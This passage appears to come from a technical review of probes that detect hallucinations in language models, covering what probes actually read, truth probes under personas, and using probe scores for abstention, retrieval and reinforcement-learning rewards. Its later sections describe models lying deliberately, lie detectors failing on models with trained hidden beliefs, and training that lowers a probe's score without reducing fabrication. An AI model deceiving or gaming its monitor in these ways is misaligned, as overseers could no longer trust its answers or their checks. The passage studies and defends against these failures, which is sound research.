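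A simple calculation shows how similar the models would have to be. Suppose the generator writes a true detail when it knows the fact and a false one when it doesn't. The probe reads only whether its own model knows the fact, and the two models agree on this for a share a of both the true and the false details. Then

AUC on other text = 0.5 + (2a − 1) × (AUC on own text − 0.5)

If the AUC is 0.89 on the model's own text and 0.86 on another model's, the agreement a between the models is 96%. Such close agreement seems unlikely for models from four families with 7 to 70 billion parameters, although long answers contain many details that all of them know.

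Obeso and colleagues found that probes detect errors better when a larger model reads the text, which favours the reader explanation over failed recall. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B gets a date wrong and Llama-3.3-70B can recall the right one. A probe on the larger model that detects failed recall should give the date a low score and miss the error, whereas one that reads the model's judgement of the text should catch it.

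However, this experiment used LoRA probes, whose adapters can learn a computation that the original model doesn't perform, such as comparing a name in the text with what the model has learned about the subject. In that case, training builds a fact-checker from the model's knowledge instead of revealing one that was already there. Larger models also got more adapter weights, so the effect of model size is hard to separate from the effect of adapter capacity.

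The adapters can explain only a small part of the result, at least when a model reads its own text. On Llama-3.1-8B's LongFact answers, the linear probe, which reads the unmodified hidden states, has an AUC of 0.854, compared with 0.894 for the LoRA probe. It therefore achieves about 90% of the LoRA probe's lead over guessing. It is unknown whether this also holds for text from other models. Gupta and Buscaldi used unmodified readers, but with small models and on a different task.

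### How far cues alone can go

Surface cues would transfer between models with little loss, because the text is the same for every reader. They can also produce a respectable AUC. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 entities, with these invented numbers:

| Type | Supported | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 285 | 15 |
| People | 320 | 80 |
| Exact figures | 165 | 135 |

A classifier that gives every exact figure a high score, every person a medium one and every city a low one has an AUC of 0.74. It does as well as token entropy does on Llama-3.1-8B's LongFact answers, even though it uses no information about whether any particular detail is true.

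Entity type can't be the main cue for Obeso and colleagues' probes, because the AUC was also broadly similar within each type, where a classifier that used only the type would score 0.5. But finer cues are available within a type, including how rare a name is, how long the span is and where it comes in the sentence. Another cue is the difficulty of the question, which a probe can detect before the answer begins.

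A different concern is that a probe may memorise the labels. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to test for this. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by learning the labels word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

For a hallucination probe, a researcher could toss a coin to label every distinct name, date and number in the dataset, then retrain the same probe on those labels. If the probe is 85% accurate on the real labels and 55% accurate on the random ones, its selectivity is 30 points, and memorising can explain little of its success. If it is instead 80% accurate on the random labels, it has enough capacity to memorise many of the entities, and its accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence about the hidden states.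 This is a particular concern for LoRA probes, because their adapters can contain millions of weights.

A probe with high selectivity may still rely on surface cues. For example, it can learn that rare names are often wrong without memorising any of them, because the pattern also holds for names it has never seen. Control tasks measure how much the classifier itself contributes, so testing for surface cues requires changing the information in the text.

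### Whether a probe reads beliefs

Even a probe that separates true from false statements perfectly might not reveal what a model believes. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a language model's behaviour is too limited for us to infer its beliefs. It only produces text or probabilities for text, whereas people reveal their beliefs through a wide range of actions. Anything in the prompt or missing from it can also affect the response, so no prompt can establish what the model "really thinks" independently of context.

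This problem remains when a probe reads the hidden states, because researchers label the training statements by whether they are true, not by whether the model believes them. If the true statements in the training set are also the ones that appear most often on the web, the probe could learn to detect either truth or frequent repetition, and researchers can't determine which from its accuracy on similar statements. Testing it on common misconceptions would distinguish the two, because these are often repeated but false.

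A probe score that is reliably higher for invented dates than for correct ones is useful to an operator whether or not the model has beliefs. This is a good reason to use probes as error detectors, but it doesn't show that a model knows its answer is wrong.

Another reply defines belief by its role. An internal state might count as a belief in a limited sense if it tracks whether statements are true, stays consistent between contexts and affects what the model does. But there may be no single state that does all this. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude uses one mechanism to say that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. A probe trained on ready-made statements may read the mechanism for confirming facts, which might not be the one that fails when a model invents a name.

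Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, objects more formally that no probe can label every sentence correctly if the language can describe the probe. Someone can then write a sentence stating that the probe will score that very sentence as false, and whichever label the probe gives it will be wrong. Jansma trained a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B that was 94% accurate on 36 ordinary sentences but gave erratic scores to sentences of this kind. The argument rules out a perfect truth detector, but has little bearing on whether a probe can detect a wrong birth date.

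### The persona experiment

Interventions can test whether a model's answers depend on what a truth probe reads. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models accepted between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' scores for these falsehoods also moved towards "true".

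If the shift in the probe's direction caused the shift in the answers, removing that direction should bring the answers back. For a direction u of length 1, the usual way to remove it from a hidden state h is

new h = h − (h·u)u

If h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then h·u = 2, and the new hidden state is h − 2u = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Its product with u is 0, so a probe using this direction gets no information from it. The part of h at right angles to u is unchanged.

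Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If a persona raised acceptance from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave acceptance at about 57%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model generates its answer. The probe's score correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A probe can therefore predict an answer closely without detecting the information that produces it.

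The result covers only linear probes, and Ghosh is less confident about the mechanism than about the effect. A model may store the same information in several places, so that removing one copy changes little, as Che and Li's results for Llama 3.1 8B also suggested. The persona experiment involves role-play with familiar falsehoods, not invented details. It weakens the claim that truth probes read the information a model acts on, but a probe can detect errors without reading that information.

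The persona's effect on the scores is a more practical problem for detection. To isolate this effect, *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares statements on the same topic that are all false today, but only some of which the historical figure the model is playing would have believed. Any consistent difference in the probe's scores between the two groups must then come from the persona's views, not from present-day truth. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models also represent traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas, and that probes may become less accurate when the model isn't acting as the standard assistant. A hallucination probe trained on ordinary answers could have the same problem when a user asks for a reply in character.

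### Fabricating and lying

Truth probes and hallucination probes are easy to confuse because both respond to false text. In 2025 work on honesty, Anthropic defines lying as generating statements the model believes are false. In one of its test settings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implies that the user intends to misuse the information. Such an answer is a lie under this definition if the model has the right answer and withholds it, whereas Llama is fabricating when it makes up a victim's name because it has no name to give.

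Lies also help separate the explanations for a probe's score. A lie about a well-known fact involves no failed recall, so a probe that detects failed recall should miss it, but a reader that knows the fact should still notice that the text is wrong. Good results on lies don't guarantee good results on fabrications, or the reverse, because a model can have the right answer when it lies and lack it when it fabricates. At the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that every lie detector based on activations or token probabilities was much less accurate on models trained to have hidden beliefs than on models prompted to lie.

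### Experiments that could decide

The existing results are consistent with the probe detecting a mixture of signals. Failed recall and obscurity seem to explain much of its success on short questions, while the results on other models' text suggest that it detects the model's judgement of what it reads. It is unclear how much of the performance on long answers comes from surface cues, because Obeso and colleagues' main comparison includes neither a text-only classifier nor a test with entities matched for frequency.

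A text-only comparison should start with features that contain no knowledge of the subject, such as the entity's type, length, position and frequency on the web. A classifier trained on these features, with the same labels as the probe, would show how well surface cues alone predict hallucinations. If it reached 0.80 on Llama-3.1-8B's LongFact answers, such cues could account for most of the linear probe's 0.854. A large language model that receives only the text would be a poor control, because its predictions would also draw on its own knowledge and its skill at interpreting text.

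It is hard to match fabricated and supported entities for frequency when the fabricated ones don't exist. An invented person has no page views, and few real people in the answers will be equally obscure. A better approach is to use names and dates that occur with both labels, such as "San Diego" or "1962", which will be right in some answers and wrong in others. If a researcher computes the AUC separately for each such string and averages the results, any classifier that uses only the string scores exactly 0.5. This controls fully for frequency and length, but cues in the surrounding text remain.

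To distinguish failed recall from a reader's judgement, researchers could train linear probes on several unmodified readers and ask each reader about the facts in the text. The most informative details are those that the generator got wrong and the reader knows. High scores on these details would favour the reader's judgement, while low scores would favour failed recall. Researchers could also replace "Jonathan M. Madero" with the victim's real name. If the score stays high, the probe is probably responding to the gap in the model's knowledge or to the kind of detail, not to the error.

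The most direct test of what the probe detects would be to change what the model knows. A researcher could choose obscure people whose birth years the model invents, then fine-tune one copy of the model on the correct years and a second copy on other facts about the same people. The names would become equally familiar to both copies, but only the first would learn the birth years. After checking that fine-tuning had not shifted the original linear probe's scores on unrelated text, the researcher would use that probe to score the same false years in both copies. If the probe detects the model's judgement that text it reads is false, the score should rise in the first copy, which can now recognise the error. If it detects failed recall, the score should fall in the first copy, which can now recall the year. If it detects how familiar the person is, the score should fall by about the same amount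 in both.

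## Acting on the score: abstaining, retrieving, stopping and retraining

To make use of a probe's score while the model is still writing, a system needs a threshold and something to do when a token exceeds it. The control loop has three steps:

1. The probe scores the token that the model has just written.
2. If the score is below the threshold, the model continues.
3. If the score is above it, the system stops the answer, replaces it with "I don't know", looks up the detail, or deletes the last few tokens and has the model write them again.

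False alarms do more harm with some of these actions than with others. An unnecessary search takes a little time, but stopping the model when it was right loses a correct answer.

### Abstaining on short questions

Obeso and colleagues tested abstention on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with responses graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They used KL-regularised probes and replaced the response with an abstention as soon as any token scored above 0.5. The table shows each model's results with and without this rule. The last two columns convert the percentages into answers per 100 questions.

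| Model | Accuracy on attempted questions | Questions attempted | Right answers per 100 | Wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.9% → 50.4% | 76.1% → 19.1% | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% → 48.8% | 10.1% → 2.2% | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 18.6% → 37.6% | 29.5% → 7.6% | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.1% → 23.2% | 59.8% → 9.2% | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 |
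| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.5% → 11.3% | 79.4% → 11.2% | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 |

The rule removes 80% to 87% of each model's wrong answers, but also 46% to 71% of its right ones. With Llama-3.3-70B, it leaves 19.1% of the questions answered. Choosing that 19.1% at random would have kept 5.3 right answers per 100 questions asked, and the probe keeps nearly twice as many.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer counts as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −c, Llama-3.3-70B scores 21.2 − 54.9c per 100 questions without the probe and 9.6 − 9.5c with it. The probe therefore helps if c is above about 0.26. But if c is above about 1, the score is negative even with the probe, and answering nothing would be better. At this threshold, the system therefore doesn't suit medicine or law, where a wrong answer usually does more harm than a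 right one does good. A lower threshold raises accuracy further but leaves even fewer answers.

The probe wrongly stops 55% of Llama-3.3-70B's correct answers here, whereas on trivia a LoRA probe for the same model caught 95% of the errors with 10% false alarms. One likely reason is that the trivia set leaves out questions the model gets right only some of the time. If a model guesses a date and happens to be right, a high score accurately reflects its uncertainty, but stopping the response still loses a correct answer. The rule also applies to every token of the response, not just the answer, and Obeso and colleagues used the same threshold of 0.5 for all five models. They conclude that losing about half of the correct answers makes the approach impractical for now.

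### Stopping a long answer

Stopping at the first high score is a much harsher rule for long answers, because every supported entity is another chance for a false alarm. If each supported entity has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, an answer with n of them and no errors at all will stop with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Supported entities | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
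| Chance of a false stop | 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

Limiting false stops to 10% of answers with 20 entities would require a false positive rate of about 0.5% per entity. If the scores follow two normal distributions with an AUC of 0.90, as in the earlier example of shifted thresholds, lowering the false positive rate from 10% to 0.5% would reduce recall from 70% to about 22%.

False alarms probably cluster in answers about obscure subjects, so the rule would stop fewer correct answers than the formula predicts. But even justified stops are a problem in long text. If an answer contains five fabrications and the probe catches each with a probability of 70%, it has only a 0.2% chance of missing all five. Nearly every such answer would end early, even if 45 of its 50 details were right. For long text, an operator would do better to mark the doubtful detail, leave out the sentence or check the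 detail against a source.

### Looking up evidence

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The usual version searches once, before the model answers. *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, describes a newer approach that can search several times as the model writes, depending on what information the model needs.

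FLARE (2023) began this line of work with token probabilities. The model drafts a sentence, and if any token's probability is below a threshold, the system searches for evidence and has the model rewrite the sentence. Suppose the draft is "Anna Keller moved to Geneva in 1962" and the year has a low probability. The system can drop the year and search for the rest, so that the guess doesn't influence the results. DRAGIN (2024) also uses the model's attention weights to decide when to search and to choose the words for the query. Both methods rely on token uncertainty, so they share its weaknesses on long text.

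Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SeaKR*, turned to hidden states. Before each reasoning step, their system samples 20 continuations from Llama 2 7B and records the middle-layer hidden state at the end of each. It then measures how much these 20 vectors differ by computing the determinant of their Gram matrix, a table of the products of every pair. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of c, the determinant is

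1 × 1 − c × c = 1 − c²

The score is 0.02 if the vectors are nearly parallel (c = 0.99) and 0.75 if they are 60 degrees apart (c = 0.5). A high score means that the continuations disagree, so the system runs a search. It then adds each of the top three search results to the prompt in turn, measures the score again, and keeps the result that gives the lowest score.

On questions that require combining several facts, SeaKR did better than the earlier methods DRAGIN and FLARE. On HotpotQA, for example, its F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 39.7, compared with 34.2 for DRAGIN and 22.1 for FLARE. On Natural Questions, which has simpler questions, SeaKR scored 35.5 and FLARE 35.9. Yao and colleagues also found that choosing and using the evidence well contributed more than deciding when to search, so the results only partly support using hidden states to trigger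 a search. The method also takes a lot of computation, since one step with a search requires about 80 sampled continuations, 20 to decide whether to search and 60 to compare the three results.

A trained probe avoids the sampling. In *Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the model drafts a chain of reasoning and an answer, and the system averages the hidden states over the draft's tokens. Small neural networks at several layers take these averages as input, and their combined output determines whether the system searches for documents. The networks are trained on 26,060 drafts labelled by whether the answer was right. After a search, the model drafts a new answer with the documents in its prompt, and the process repeats until the networks' output no longer triggers a search or the system reaches a limit. Some of the training drafts were written with documents, so the networks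 also learn to detect when the documents have not helped.

Probing-RAG reduced the number of searches by about half on average. Searching less can also improve accuracy, because irrelevant documents can mislead a model. Gemma 2B's accuracy on trivia fell from 45.4% to 38.8% when it searched once for every question. Averaged over five datasets, Gemma 2B reached 35.8% with Probing-RAG, compared with 29.2% without any search and 25.1% with DRAGIN. By exact match, a stricter measure, Probing-RAG scored 22.8% and DRAGIN 22.4%. With 2,500 questions, that gap could easily be chance. With Mistral 7B, the lead by exact match was 1.8 points.

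ETC (2025) looks at how entropy changes from one token to the next. If entropy rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.9, the increases are 0.2 and 0.5, so uncertainty is rising at an increasing rate, which can justify a search before any single value is high. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) argues that signals from inside the model may not reliably indicate correctness, and estimates uncertainty from the pre-training corpus instead. This is consistent with Cheang and colleagues' finding that a false fact the model recalls with confidence looks much like a true one in its hidden states. A search triggered by internal signals may therefore never run for such an error.

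*Retrieval as Generation* (2026) trains the model to decide for itself whether to search or answer, by writing a different special marker for each. In a two-dimensional plot, the hidden states just before the two markers form separate clusters. Some separation is expected, because the model computes its choice of marker from the hidden state at that position. The plot doesn't show whether the model searches when it would otherwise be wrong.

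None of these systems uses a token-level fabrication probe as its trigger, although such a probe seems well suited to the task. It indicates which detail to look up, and a false alarm causes only one unnecessary search. In the earlier example of an answer with 50 entities, 10 of them fabricated, a LoRA probe would trigger about 11 searches instead of the 50 needed to check every entity.

### Backing up and rewriting

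A system without a search engine could delete a flagged detail and let the model try again until the probe accepts the result. Suppose the model gives the right year in 20% of its attempts, and the probe accepts 90% of right years and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted years that are right is then

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

This more than doubles the accuracy and takes an average of 2.4 attempts for each year. But if the model hasn't learned the year and gives the right one in only 1% of attempts, 3% of the accepted years are right. The system would nearly always replace a flagged error with one that the probe misses, which is worse for the reader than leaving the flag in place. Rewriting from memory therefore makes sense only when the model is likely to have learned the right answer.

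*FactCheckmate* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) intervenes before the model starts to answer. A small neural network uses the hidden states of the question to estimate the probability that the answer will be correct. If the estimate is 0.3 or less, a second network computes a vector and adds it to the hidden state at the question's last token. The second network was trained to move this hidden state towards the one the model has after processing the question together with the correct answer. Another version of the system samples up to 30 adjustments and uses the one that gets the highest estimate from the first network.

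Alnuhait and colleagues report that the outputs are 34.4% more factual on average. This figure is the margin by which adjusted answers won more often than unadjusted ones when GPT-4o compared them, not the share of errors removed. An answer can win without being correct. If the right answer is "May 2024", GPT-4o can rate "May" above "2025". The test covered only questions with short answers.

Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, check every token during generation without a trained probe. Each candidate token gets the score

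0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × probability

where similarity is the cosine between the candidate's hidden state and the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far. Candidates below 0.4 are out. The system then groups the accepted tokens into segments, scores these for smoothness and agreement with the prompt, and rewrites the weakest token of a doubtful segment together with its neighbours, up to three times. If the assembled answer still scores poorly, the system tries again or responds that it can't answer.

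On seven test sets, most of which supply a document with each question, Token-Guard raised the average F1 of Llama-3.1-8B from 28.3 to 51.0 and that of Qwen3-8B from 44.3 to 54.0. The best other decoding methods reached 34.7 and 45.8. Some of the gain comes from Token-Guard's prompt, which tells the model to rely on the document. Without that prompt, the average F1 on two of the test sets fell from 56.2 to 43.9. Removing the token scores instead lowered it more, to 37.3.

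The formula suggests these gains would not carry over fully to answers from memory. A candidate with a similarity of 0.67 passes whatever its probability, because 0.6 × 0.67 is already 0.4. "1961" and "1962" are likely to have similar hidden states in the same sentence, so the score is little help in telling which is right. It measures whether a token fits the text so far, which is more useful when that text includes the source. Zhu and colleagues note that the method can't make up for missing domain knowledge.

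### Delays and deployment

A linear probe itself adds almost no delay, and small neural networks add little. Alnuhait and colleagues found that generation took 0.9% to 1.7% longer with their two small networks on three Llama models. Token-Guard needs more computation per step because it compares the hidden states of several candidate tokens.

Acting on the score causes most of the delay. If each search took one second, running the 11 searches in the example one at a time would add 11 seconds to an answer. A system that deletes text could hold back each entity until the probe has scored its last token. At 50 tokens per second, a typical five-token entity would appear a tenth of a second late, which few readers would notice. Showing every token immediately would avoid this delay, but readers would see some false details before the system removed them.

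Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production use, and the other results in this section also come from research experiments rather than live services.

### Training the model on the score

A developer can use the score to train the model to fabricate less, rather than intervening in every answer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. Checking the facts in every output with a search engine takes a lot of resources, and a probe can provide an approximate reward with far fewer.

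Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this at the interpretability company Goodfire with Google's Gemma 3 12B and the LongFact++ prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels for four probes:

- A localisation probe finds the entities in an answer.
- A classification probe estimates whether each one is hallucinated.
- A retraction probe scores the model's attempts to withdraw a false detail.
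- A correction probe scores its attempts to replace a false detail with a true one.

When the classification probe flags an entity, the model decides in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a passage to match. The reward is the score from the retraction or correction probe, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, compared with $344,064 for Gemini with web search.

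With the full system running, the number of hallucinations fell by 58%. In this version, the model writes 32 possible responses to each flag, and the probes help choose the best. Of every 100 hallucinations by the original model:

| Outcome | Hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Avoided because the trained model fabricates less | 10 |
| Avoided because earlier corrections appear in the answer | 35 |
| Resolved by the corrections and retractions (net) | 13 |
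| Remaining | 42 |

Training alone accounts for only the first 10. The largest effect comes from inserting corrections while the model is still writing, which seems to make it more careful in the rest of the answer. It also makes slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64. Even the untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections.

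Missed hallucinations still limit the system. At a threshold of 0.7, 85% of the monitor's flags were correct, but it caught only 56% of the hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of the hallucinations the monitor caught, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. So out of 100 hallucinations that reach the monitor, the model corrects about 12 and retracts about 20.

The trained model made almost the same number of claims per answer as before, so its 10% improvement did not come from making fewer claims. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. Gemini produced the training labels and also judged the final answers, using the same prompts and tools. Some of the measured improvement could therefore reflect what Gemini tends to accept rather than what is true, although Prasad and colleagues also checked the labels manually.

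### When training fools the probe

A model rewarded for a low hallucination score may learn to lower the score without fabricating less. If the probe reads the hidden states of the model being trained, this can happen without any change to the text. Suppose an invented date gets a score of 0.80, which corresponds to a weighted sum of 1.39 before the sigmoid. If training shifts the hidden state so that the sum falls by 2, the score drops to 0.35. The date is still false, but the reward is higher and the probe no longer flags it.

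Prasad and colleagues prevent this by running the text through a frozen copy of the original model to compute the reward. The hidden states then depend only on the text, so the model being trained can improve its score only by changing what it writes. It could still learn to write false corrections that the probe fails to flag, and the ratings for legibility and relevance exclude only some of these.

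Prasad and colleagues' results suggest that little of this happened in 360 training steps. The reward probes were about as good at identifying successful corrections and retractions when run on the trained model's hidden states as when run on the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might change this.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses a similar reward for a system that plans searches, selects evidence and writes answers. A frozen classifier estimates the risk of hallucination from the activity of the attention heads, and the reward combines a penalty for this risk with a score for the answer's word overlap with a reference answer. The reference provides some protection because a wrong answer that the classifier rates as low-risk will usually overlap less with it, but long, open-ended answers rarely have a reference.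 Freezing the classifier's weights is also not enough protection by itself, because training can still change the attention activity it uses as input unless that activity also comes from a frozen model.

A probe can also become less useful as a monitor even if training never disguises an error. Suppose a model writes 100 fabrications and the probe catches 70. If training on the probe's score eliminates 60 of those 70 and none of the 30 that it misses, 40 fabrications remain and the probe catches 10 of them. Its recall has dropped from 70% to 25%, although the model is much more accurate. Prasad and colleagues reduce this problem by using separate probes for monitoring and for the reward. An operator could also remeasure recall after training, on newly labelled answers from the trained model.
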